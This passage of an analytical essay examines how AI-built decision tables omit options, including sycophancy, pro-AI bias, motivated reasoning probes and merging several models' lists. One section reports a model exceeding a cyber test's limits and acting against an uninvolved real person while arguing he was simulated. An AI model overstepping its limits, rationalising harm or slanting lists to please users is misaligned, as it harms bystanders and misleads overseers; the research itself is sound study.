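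A reviewer who sees the list first can't check it independently. In the sepsis experiment, merely naming a plan drew experts towards it, even if they would hardly ever have chosen it alone. If reviewers of a decision table respond in the same way, the list they were supposed to check is partly responsible for their approval. However, the experiment didn't ask physicians to think of treatments themselves, so it doesn't show how seeing a list affects which options people think of.

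Gettys has more direct evidence on listing. People who saw one specific example of a general strategy rarely worked out the strategy or thought of other examples, but people who were given the strategy could usually apply it. A reviewer who reads "build a multi-storey car park" may therefore not think of other ways to create spaces, let alone ways to reduce the number of cars. "Reduce the demand for parking" would be a better prompt. In one study by Bond and colleagues, sample objectives similarly narrowed students' thinking.

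A model's list can include good options that the reviewer would have missed, since most people think of only a few of the good options available. When the AI gave physicians good options to consider, the share who chose one rose from 29.7% to 57.2%, a gain of 27.5 points, compared with a 16-point increase in poor choices when the options were poor. A model whose lists were usually good could therefore improve decisions on average even if physicians followed it uncritically. But the main reason for having a reviewer is to catch the bad lists, and physicians who saw those made more poor choices.

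Reviewers would keep most of the benefit if they wrote their own list from the facts of the decision and saved it before looking at the model's. Any good option that appears on only one list reveals a gap in the other. Simon and Siebert recommend the same order for objectives. Sivaraman and colleagues didn't test this order, though two of the physicians in their study said they would rather see the options to avoid after making an initial decision.

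An experiment from the early 1980s comes close to testing this. Gettys and his colleagues had pairs of students work on the parking problem in separate rooms. Each student saw the other's ideas on a screen as they came in, but believed they came from an experimental AI program. These pairs listed 41% more actions than pairs who worked alone and had their lists merged afterwards. About two thirds of the extra actions were minor variations on the other student's ideas, and the combined lists did not differ significantly in quality. Pairs who talked face to face did worse than both other kinds of pairs, and no better than one person alone.

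So seeing someone else's ideas didn't damage the lists in that experiment. But the students were already producing their own ideas and saw the suggestions one at a time, whereas a reviewer opens a finished table. Merging the students' lists gave nearly all the benefit of exchanging ideas without either student seeing the other's work, which is encouraging for the own-list-first procedure. Lists by several models could be merged in the same way.

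Writing a list takes time, and the physicians spent a median of only 106 seconds on each case. For routine decisions, the extra work may not be worthwhile. When it is, Gettys recommends choosing people who are good at divergent thinking, training them to analyse the problem, and merging the lists they write separately. His laboratory had evidence for each measure but never tried all three together.

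A developer can also test whether a review process catches omissions. The developer takes a decision with a known good option, deletes that option from the model's list, and shows the list to some reviewers before they write their own and to others afterwards. For the old server, the developer would delete the backup option and count how many reviewers in each group add it back.

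## Lists that favour a preferred answer

The omissions described so far could all have been honest mistakes. But someone can also leave an item off a list because it would count against the answer they already prefer. They choose the options, outcomes and objectives that lead to that answer, and every later step in the reasoning can still be valid.

### Making a supplier win

Suppose a company scores three suppliers on price, speed and the cost of switching to them.

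| Supplier | Price | Speed | Switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 20 | 0 | 75 |

C has the highest total and B the lowest. If the list omits switching cost, B's total rises to 80 and B wins, because only B has a switching cost. The addition is still correct, and choosing the highest total is still the right rule. B trails C by 15 points, so a manager who wanted B could work out in advance that omitting any of B's drawbacks worth more than 15 points would be enough.

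The manager could also keep switching cost on the list and count speed twice, by listing both "fast delivery" and "short lead times". B then scores 100, C 95 and A 90. Or the manager could leave out A and C and compare B with a supplier that scores 50.

A list can favour a preferred answer without anyone lying or planning it. Switching is a one-off cost, so leaving it out of a comparison of yearly costs may seem reasonable. The three objectives can make seven different lists, and B comes first on two of them (speed alone, and price with speed). A manager who prefers B, tries several lists and stops when the result feels right will tend to stop at one of those two.

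A language model could learn the same habit in training. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will strengthen a model's tendency to list mostly the advantages of the user's favourite option. The company loses 15 points by choosing B over C whatever made the list incomplete, but the remedy depends on the cause. A warning that the list is probably incomplete may help someone who was in a hurry, but someone who wants B can respond by adding more of B's advantages.

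### AI among the recommended options

One possible bias is towards AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models for this in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and seven open-weight models. They first asked the models 100 general questions, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?", to get five ranked recommendations on investments, fields of study, careers and startups.

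AI appeared in 75% of the lists and was usually first when it did, with an average rank of 1.23. It was in nearly every list of startups or fields of study, 61% of the career lists, and 41% of the investment lists. Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias because no correct figure exists for how often AI should appear.

Their other two experiments compared models' estimates with official records. One used 2,004 job records from the US Department of Labor, half of them for AI-related jobs. The researchers matched the two halves on year, occupation, state, industry and wage level, and asked each model to estimate the salaries. The other experiment used 608 yearly records of how many degrees and other credentials a university or college programme had awarded. Half were for AI programmes and half for similar programmes in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity.

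| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average overestimate of salaries, AI jobs | 11.0% |
| Average overestimate of salaries, matched jobs | 3.5% |
| Change in estimated salary when only the job title becomes AI-related | +10.2% |
| Extra overestimate of credentials awarded, AI programmes | 28.5% |

All 11 models leaned towards AI in both experiments. Errors of this size can reverse a choice. If an AI job pays $100,000 and another job pays $105,000, estimates with the average errors would be about $111,000 and $108,700, so the AI job would appear to pay more. A table could include the right options and objectives and still favour AI because the values in it are skewed.

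Some of this may be sound advice, since AI has been growing quickly and someone who asks for the most promising startup ideas "right now" may well want to hear about it. Trabelsi and colleagues cite other work that found words like "best" and "now" make models recommend AI more often.

The salary result is also less conclusive because the official figure is the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation in an area, and employers can pay more. If they pay AI specialists well above that rate, a model whose estimates reflect actual pay will appear to overestimate AI salaries. In the 495 closest pairs, the official figure was only 2.7% higher for the AI job, but the real difference in pay could be larger.

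The credentials experiment avoids this problem by using actual counts, but its result is less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 46%. The extra overestimate fell to 14.6% among programmes with a record from the previous year, so it seems to have been largest where the models had the least information.

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes. Training text may link AI with growth and innovation, developers tell models they are AI assistants, and people may prefer ambitious answers. The first seems most likely to me, because it would affect competing companies' models in the same way and doesn't require anyone to have a motive. The instructions in the recommendation experiment didn't tell the model it was an AI, although its training may have.

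The bias in these results need not be self-serving. To test whether it is, researchers would have to check whether each model favours its own developer over rivals, or whether models favour AI more than another field with equally enthusiastic coverage. But even a bias that comes only from training text would skew a list, and a second model used as a check might well share it.

### Reasons that follow the answer

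Sycophancy is the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether step-by-step reasoning prevents it. They gave six models roughly 3,000 questions with correct answers and roughly 3,000 on matters of judgment, such as everyday moral problems. They then repeated each question with a suggested answer, attributed either to the user ("I think the answer might be...") or to a Stanford professor.

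The next table shows how often a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to the wrong answer the professor then suggested.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 22 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 25 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to switch. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The models were more sycophantic on matters of judgment, which include most decisions about objectives.

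Feng and colleagues also read the reasoning of the three open-weight models in cases where the models had given in to the suggested answer. On factual questions, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded with the suggested one. Less often, it included a false claim or an arithmetic mistake. On matters of judgment, the main fault was that the model gave the advantages of the suggested option and left out its drawbacks.

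If a manager says they like supplier B, one-sided reasoning would lead the model to list price and speed but omit switching cost, so that B wins. A reader couldn't detect the omission from the two scores, which are accurate, or from the style, because the biased reasoning had about the same length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone as the unbiased reasoning. Anyone auditing a record like DeLLMa's would have to look for the winning option's drawbacks themselves.

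Feng and colleagues describe the models as "strategically" ignoring trade-offs, which goes further than the evidence. The drawbacks are missing from the texts, but a model could omit them simply because the suggestion had focused it on one option.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked inside models for signs that the answer comes before the reasons. They gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a label hidden in the formatting. If a model chose the hinted answer only when it saw the hint, they counted its reasoning as motivated. If it would have chosen that answer anyway, they counted it as merely agreeing with the hint. They left out cases where the reasoning openly mentioned the hint.

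They then trained a probe, a statistical model that makes predictions from another model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe could partly predict whether the hint would change the model's answer. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random motivated case higher than a random other case, was between 65% and 82%. Guessing would get 50%.

The researchers also asked GPT-5 nano to read the finished reasoning and judge whether the hint had changed the answer. Before the answering model had produced any reasoning, the probe could separate motivated answers from mere agreement about as well as GPT-5 nano did. It did better than GPT-5 nano when it used the answering model's activity at the end of the reasoning. This suggests that a developer with access to a model's internals might detect a slant in a list of objectives that nobody could find by reading the list.

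However, a prediction made in advance doesn't prove that the model had already decided. A model is more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure, so the probe may have detected uncertainty instead of a decision. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they still need to find out which features the probe relies on. Feng and colleagues found that the leaning often changed during the reasoning. Sometimes a model drifted from its original answer towards the suggested one, and sometimes it favoured the suggestion at first but moved back towards its original answer. So a model may have a leaning before it starts writing, but the leaning doesn't always determine the answer.

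### A harm that the model could describe

A list can also leave out a harm that the model would recognise if asked about it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it acted against someone who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

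In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the most serious case in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the person was real and uninvolved. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be outside the task and harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued in every run where they let it.

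An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack the person, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often continued in cases where, when asked separately, they said that continuing would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question, since when the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, including Mythos 5.

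When models continued, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A model can therefore have information about an outcome without weighing it. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, when Mythos 5 stopped short of the most serious step, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles and often did not consider who would be harmed.

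An agent calculating expected utility can leave a harm out, or include it with a probability too low to change the decision. Suppose an action gains 10 points for the task but loses 500 if the people it affects are real. The action is worth taking only if the probability that they are real is below 2%. An agent that leaves the harm out scores the action at 10 and goes ahead. An agent that includes the harm but sets the probability at 1% gets 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5 and also goes ahead, though its calculation looks more careful because it lists the harm.

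In a report on separate incidents in its own tests, Anthropic identified two recurring problems that roughly match these. One was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the person in the AISI case was simulated. For example, it cited the person's use of AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. It also argued circularly that the test must have a solution, so the route it had found must be part of the test.

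Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the person was simulated. They take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, since the errors always favoured continuing the task. But the person was real, so any argument for the wrong conclusion had to favour simulation. A stronger test would include cases where the person really is simulated, to see whether the models make as many errors in arguing that the person is real.

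Two other findings do support Järviniemi and colleagues' interpretation. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. As it continued the task, it also became more likely to describe the person as simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they didn't have the training data to check.

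Before any calculation, a scaffold could directly prompt the model to list who outside the task each option might harm, then add the answers to the table. This would help with harms missing from the model's original list, but not with a probability that the model's reasoning had lowered to 1%. The scaffold should probably remove any option that might cause serious harm, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty in the table.

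### Ignorance, haste or a preferred answer

These experiments tested advice, estimates, answers to questions and behaviour during a task. None had a model fill in an expected-utility table, so they don't show how often a model would slant one, or by how much.

Most bad lists may come from ignorance or haste, which are simpler explanations than a preference for one answer. Students and GPT-4o Mini both left important objectives off their lists when nobody had suggested an answer. If ignorance and haste are enough to produce such gaps, a missing drawback is weak evidence of a preference. Haste may even explain part of the bias towards AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found, because they turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum.

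Models also don't reliably slant their answers in the situations where people do. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of political opinion with ten models. In one of the original studies, people moved closer to their party's position when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. Across the four studies, the correlations between the models' average answers and people's ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers couldn't score them on some studies.

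This is a good reason not to assume that a model will slant a list whenever a person would. Models may still slant some lists, though, since those in the sycophancy experiment often followed a one-sentence suggestion.

A developer can tell the causes apart by changing the conditions and seeing which omissions remain.

| Change | If the cause is ignorance | If the cause is haste | If the cause is a preferred answer |
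|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about the missing item | The model can't supply it | The model supplies it | The model usually supplies it |
| Allow more reasoning | Little change | Fewer omissions | Omissions may remain, with better arguments |
| Name a different favourite | No change | No change | The new favourite's drawbacks go missing |

A direct question can rule out ignorance, but it can't show whether a model was hasty or preferred one answer. The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did doesn't by itself show a motive, because a model working on a difficult task might simply not consider outsiders. Changing which option the model favours is a more useful test.

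In the supplier example, the developer would give a model the same documents with no stated preference, with a preference for B and with a preference for C. Mirtaheri and Belkin made the same kind of comparison with their hints. Suppose the model omits switching cost from 30 of 100 lists when the user states no preference, from 60 when the user favours B and from 20 when the user favours C. Ignorance or haste would explain the 30 omissions when no preference is stated, and the preference for B would explain the 30 additional omissions when the user favours B. If the model omitted switching cost from 30 lists in all three cases, there would be no sign that the user's preference mattered.

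The developer should count B's advantages too. Mentioning B may lead the model to cover B in more detail, which would add both advantages and drawbacks to the list. A slanted list would have more advantages and fewer drawbacks.

The developer can test for the model's own bias by changing a label instead, as Trabelsi and colleagues did with job titles. Half of the prompts could describe B as an AI company, with the same prices, delivery times and switching cost. If the model omits switching cost more often from those lists, the label caused the difference.

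If either test finds a slant, the scaffold can collect the objectives before giving the model the user's preferred supplier, or before giving it any suppliers. The manager can still add an objective later, but anyone reading the record will see that it came after the preference.

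## Having several models frame the same decision independently

A second list can reveal what the first one left out, and another model can write one in seconds. A scaffold could therefore have several models frame the same decision and combine their work before any calculation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each model gets the same facts and lists options, states and objectives without seeing the other models' lists.
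2. A merger, which may be a person, a program or another model, combines the lists and removes duplicates.
3. Someone examines every item that only one model listed, since it is either a gap in all the other lists or a mistake in that one.
4. The scaffold values every option on the merged frame.

The last step matters because one model may list backing up the server as an option but leave out data loss, which is the main reason to make a backup, while another model may list data loss but no backup. Neither model's own table would show how good the backup is.

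### Merging options, states and objectives

Options are the easiest part to merge, because the merged list contains every distinct option. States are harder to merge. Suppose one model lists "the server fails" and "the server keeps working", and another lists "data lost" and "data kept". These can't all be columns of one table, because columns can't overlap and a server can both fail and lose its data. Each state in one list has to be paired with each state in the other, which gives four combined states. In one of them, the server keeps working but the data are lost, perhaps because someone deletes them, and neither model had listed that case.

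Crossing the models' lists of factors multiplies the number of states, so the table quickly becomes very large. If three models each added one new factor with three values to DeLLMa's 729 states for apples and avocados, the table would have 19,683 states. Merging the models' objectives again risks double counting, for instance if one model lists customers' privacy and another lists prompt security updates.

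### Diagnosis lists, votes and discussions

The closest existing systems come from medicine. In *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), four models each ranked the diseases that might explain a case. A program merged synonyms, gave each disease 1/r points for its rank r on each list, and kept the five diseases with the highest totals. *MultiDx* (2026) describes a similar system in which a language model matches diseases across four separately made lists, counts how often each appears, and compares the leading candidates.

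Both systems merge lists of possible states, not options, since a doctor can't choose which disease a patient has. They also give higher scores to diseases that several models list. Under the 1/r rule, a disease that all four models rank fourth scores 4 × 1/4 = 1, the same as a disease that only one model lists and ranks first. A disease that only one model lists and ranks fifth scores 0.2. This makes sense for finding the most likely disease, but applied to options, it would tend to remove an unusual one that only one model had thought of.

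Voting on answers goes further and keeps only one item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so pooling the models' answers would have kept the right one almost every time. That is less impressive on a multiple-choice test, where the possible answers are already listed. Voting also can't add something that the frame leaves out. If three models choose between replacing the server and keeping it running, their votes don't address the backup.

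Debate can bring in a new option, but the first speaker may set the frame for everyone else. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals on 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Denser communication also made groups converge sooner. These experiments mostly compared different ways of interacting, so they are only indirect evidence for having models work without interacting.

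Seeing other models' ideas can also help. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), five models took turns adding scientific ideas to a shared list. When stronger models got more turns, the group scored higher for creativity than any single model. A scaffold could combine independent work with this kind of exchange by collecting separate lists first, then letting each model add to the merged list. Students in Gettys's parking experiment gained little from such an exchange, but it adds only one call per model.

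### The cost of a shared blind spot

Suppose each of three models misses the best option in 30% of decisions. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.3³ = 2.7% of decisions.

Now suppose that in 20% of decisions the best option is in a blind spot common to all the models. In the other 80%, each model misses it independently with probability 0.125. Each model's overall miss rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, so a developer who tested the models one at a time would notice no difference. But all three now miss the best option in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.2016, or about 20.2%, of decisions. In general, if b is the share of decisions with a common blind spot and q is the miss rate elsewhere, the probability that all m models miss is

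b + (1 − b) · qᵐ.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same formula for wrong answers. Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves b unchanged.

| Number of models | All miss, independent (%) | All miss, 20% shared blind spot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 20.0 |

If every omission lost 17.5 points, as the missing backup did in the first server table, a single model would lose an average of 5.25 points per decision. Adding two models would reduce that loss by 4.8 points if the misses were independent, but by only 1.7 with the shared blind spot. Nearly all of the 1.7-point reduction would come from the second model.

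The rate at which pairs of models miss the same option doesn't determine the shared blind spot, which is how often all the models miss it. In the example, two models both miss in 21.25% of decisions, which gives a correlation of 0.58 between their misses. With the same individual and pairwise rates, all three could miss in anywhere from 12.5% to 21.25% of decisions. Chen proves that pairwise rates are insufficient for any group of three or more models, so a developer has to count the joint misses directly.

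The same paper shows that no method of picking one model's answer can be right when every model is wrong. The same limit applies to a merged list of options, unless the merging step can build new options from the listed ones.

### How alike the models' mistakes are

Most of the evidence concerns wrong answers to questions, which are easier to score than missing options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different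 companies. So newer models may well miss fewer options without being more independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes to which k correlated votes are equivalent is

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ),

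where ρ is the average correlation. For the nine models this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement between several lists is similarly weak evidence that nothing is missing.

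Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous items, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Maths problems have less ambiguous answers, and Chen found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%).

His most relevant result comes from asking the same graduate-level science questions in two ways. When the models could see the possible answers, at least one model got each question right. When they had to produce the answer themselves, they all failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%). Thinking of options is much more like producing an answer than choosing one. But a model may fail a science question because it lacks the knowledge, which is rarely why a model would omit an option such as backing up a server. We therefore can't assume these rates apply to omitted options.

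### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Answering open-ended requests is closer to listing options, because such requests have many acceptable answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave them to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company once wrote the same motto word for word.

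These numbers overstate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that two answers with clearly different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they respond to the same request. It did find some extra similarity, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study had a usable sample of people's answers for comparison.

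Average similarity is also a poor guide to rare ideas, which are the main reason to merge lists. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the full set contained 37 different comparisons, including a glacier and a candle. Of these, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. This suggests asking each model for a long list, since its first idea is probably the one every other model will have too.

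A preference for popular choices could also lead models to miss the same unusual option. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o chose films, books and podcasts that were more popular than the ones people chose when it had no information about the user. But GPT-4o was choosing from a catalogue, so this doesn't show what it would have listed unaided.

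### Repeated samples, other developers and assigned roles

Asking one model three times is the easiest way to get three lists, but it adds the least independence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. The errors of two samples from one model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. By the formula above, 30 samples from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent estimates, and 30 from different models are equivalent to 1.65. Among models of similar accuracy, Chen found a wider gap, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.42. Combining three of these models outperformed combining three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

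Separate sessions don't make one model's ideas independent either. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) notes that ideas from separate sessions tend to vary less than ideas from separate people. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), asking for one product idea per session produced much less varied ideas than asking for many in one session. A model can avoid repeating its earlier ideas when it can see them.

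Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used predictions from models' internal activity to study how often two models accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

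The formula they use explains why. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each miss 30% of the options, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of options both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing the second model with one that misses only 20% reduces that share to 12.6%. A developer should therefore first look for models that write good lists, then prefer different families among those.

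Assigning one model different roles, often called personas, can make its answers much more varied. Moon (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, generated sets of deliberately dissimilar personas and had a model suggest unusual uses for everyday objects in each role. Its answers were 78.8% more varied than with a plain prompt, and 98.5% of them were still valid. Varied personas and constraints also helped in the product-idea study.

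But varied answers don't always contain more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, such as by telling the model it was a poet, made its answers vary much more in meaning. However, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. Expert roles may even reduce variety when the agents talk to each other. In the research-proposal experiment, groups of experts from different fields had a Vendi score of 4.65, compared with 8.08 for groups of junior researchers, though the experts' proposals were rated slightly higher for quality (8.5 versus 7.9 out of 10).

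For a scaffold, roles tied to the decision are probably more useful than eccentric ones. One model could list options for the server as the company's security officer, and another could list them as a customer whose data are on it. But whoever picks the roles has already done part of the framing, as with categories of objectives.

### Choosing from a longer list

Merging the models' lists produces more options, and models choose less accurately from long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists with exactly one correct answer and varied the number of wrong ones. The next table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy on medical diagnoses.

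| Number of options | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98.5 |
| 160 | 77.5 |
| 320 | 68.0 |
| 640 | 49.0 |

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a longer list has more wrong answers to confuse with the right one. But smaller models also came to strongly favour early items. With 160 diagnoses, three open-weight models made 46% to 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. In a merged list, this bias would favour whichever model's options came first.

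Lin and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with 160 passages from a question-answering test. The model was right 57.5% of the time when it chose from the whole list at once, 71% when it picked a winner from each small group and then compared the winners, and 76.5% when it chose from several shuffled copies of the list and then compared its choices. It scored about 95% with five options, so grouping recovered roughly a third of the loss and shuffling about half. But a repeat of the shuffling method with five random seeds averaged 54.4% for the same model and list length, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

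Grouping can also eliminate the best option in an early round, and later comparisons can't bring it back. Grouping took 42 model calls per question, while shuffling took about six.

Three merged lists would usually contain perhaps 20 or 30 options, so the drop should be much smaller than at 160. A scaffold that calculates expected utilities can also avoid the long menu by having the model value one option at a time and using code to compare the values. Every option must then be valued on the same scale. Even then, adding options makes it more likely that the model has overrated the highest-scoring one, because each valuation has some error. The scaffold should therefore have the model value the top few again before acting.

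### The merger's control over the frame

Whoever merges the models' lists decides what goes into the calculation. They might treat "back up and keep running" as a duplicate of "keep running", which would remove the best option even though no one had rejected it. They might also drop the backup option because only one model listed it.

A model that shares the other models' blind spots is a risky choice for merging their lists. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that a judge marked wrong answers as right when it made the same mistake. It also couldn't credit right answers to questions it had got wrong itself. By the same reasoning, a model that would never have thought of a backup may be more likely to consider it pointless when merging the lists.

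To solve this, the merger has to judge each item on its merits rather than rely on whichever model seems best suited to the decision. Chen gave GPT-5-mini each question along with a description of every model's strengths and asked it which model to use. It always picked the model with the best overall accuracy, so it did no better than that model alone.

A safer merger would have little discretion. It would combine two items only if it could explain why they lead to the same outcomes in every listed state, which would keep the backup separate. It would also record each combined or rejected item in its original wording. Before dropping an option that only one model listed, the scaffold could estimate its expected utility. The scaffold would have to name the obstacle before dropping an option as infeasible. Running a second merger on the same lists would show how much the result depends on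 the first merger's judgment.

### Several AI opinions and one human reviewer

If a person makes the final choice, showing them every model's opinion can create pressure to agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then decided. The AIs were simple statistical models that were 70% accurate, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

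Three advisers were better than one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6% correct) and the dating task (68% against 64%), with no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the advisers had a large effect. The next table covers income predictions with three advisers, in cases where the participant initially disagreed with the majority.

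| What the participant did | All three agreed (%) | Two against one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the majority was right | 90 | 46 |
| Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong | 21 | 60 |

A single dissenting AI made people much better at resisting bad advice but much worse at accepting good advice. With five advisers, a four-to-one split still improved people's accuracy, but a three-to-two split did not. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

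The participants saw answers rather than lists of options, but the same pressure could undo the third step of the procedure. A reviewer who learns that five models listed "replace now" and only one listed the backup may dismiss the backup, even though the lists are merged to find such items. The scaffold can show the merged list in random order and hide how many models listed each item until the reviewer has assessed it. This also works when reviewers write their own list first.

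### A test of the whole procedure

No published experiment appears to have tested the whole process of independent framing, from the models' separate lists to the final choice. Tests of diagnosis systems come closest, but they measure whether the right disease is on the final list, not whether doctors then choose a better treatment. Studies of correlated errors mostly give the models the question, and usually the possible answers too, rather than having them frame the decision themselves.

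A proper test would need decisions for which the experimenters already know some good options and the models have to think of them on their own. The phone-support benchmark could supply some if the experimenters removed the troubleshooting guide, because the benchmark's simulator can show whether a suggested fix works. Company decisions for which someone later found a better option would be more realistic, provided the models hadn't seen the outcome in training. Experts would write the answer key before seeing any model's list. Raters who didn't know where an option came from would then judge whether options missing from the key were good.

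Several ways of making the list would compete on the same decisions, with the same model doing the valuing each time.

| Method | What it would test |
|---|---|
| One model, one list | Starting point for comparison |
| One model, one list as long as a merged list | Whether length alone explains the gain |
| One model, three sessions, merged | Repeated samples |
| One model, three assigned roles, merged | Roles |
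| Three developers' models, merged | Different models |
| Three developers' models that talk before listing | Independence |

The second method is the most important control because three models together list more items than one. If a single model does as well as three when asked for 30 options, or when warned that its list is probably incomplete, there is little reason to use three.

The experimenters would record the stage at which each good option was lost. Suppose that in 100 decisions at least one model lists the best option 80 times, the merged list still contains it 74 times, and the scaffold chooses it 60 times. Then 20 failures occur because every model missed the best option, 6 because merging dropped it, and 14 because of errors in the values or probabilities. The final score should be the expected utility lost compared with the best known option.

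About 200 decisions would be enough to distinguish a joint miss rate of 20% from one of 3%, because the standard error at 20% is just under three percentage points. It would take many more decisions to detect a difference of two points, which is about what the lower correlation between model families would produce in the example above.

For some decisions, the experimenters should also give the valuing model the experts' complete list. If it still chose badly, better framing could not fix the problem, and the developers would need to improve the valuations first.
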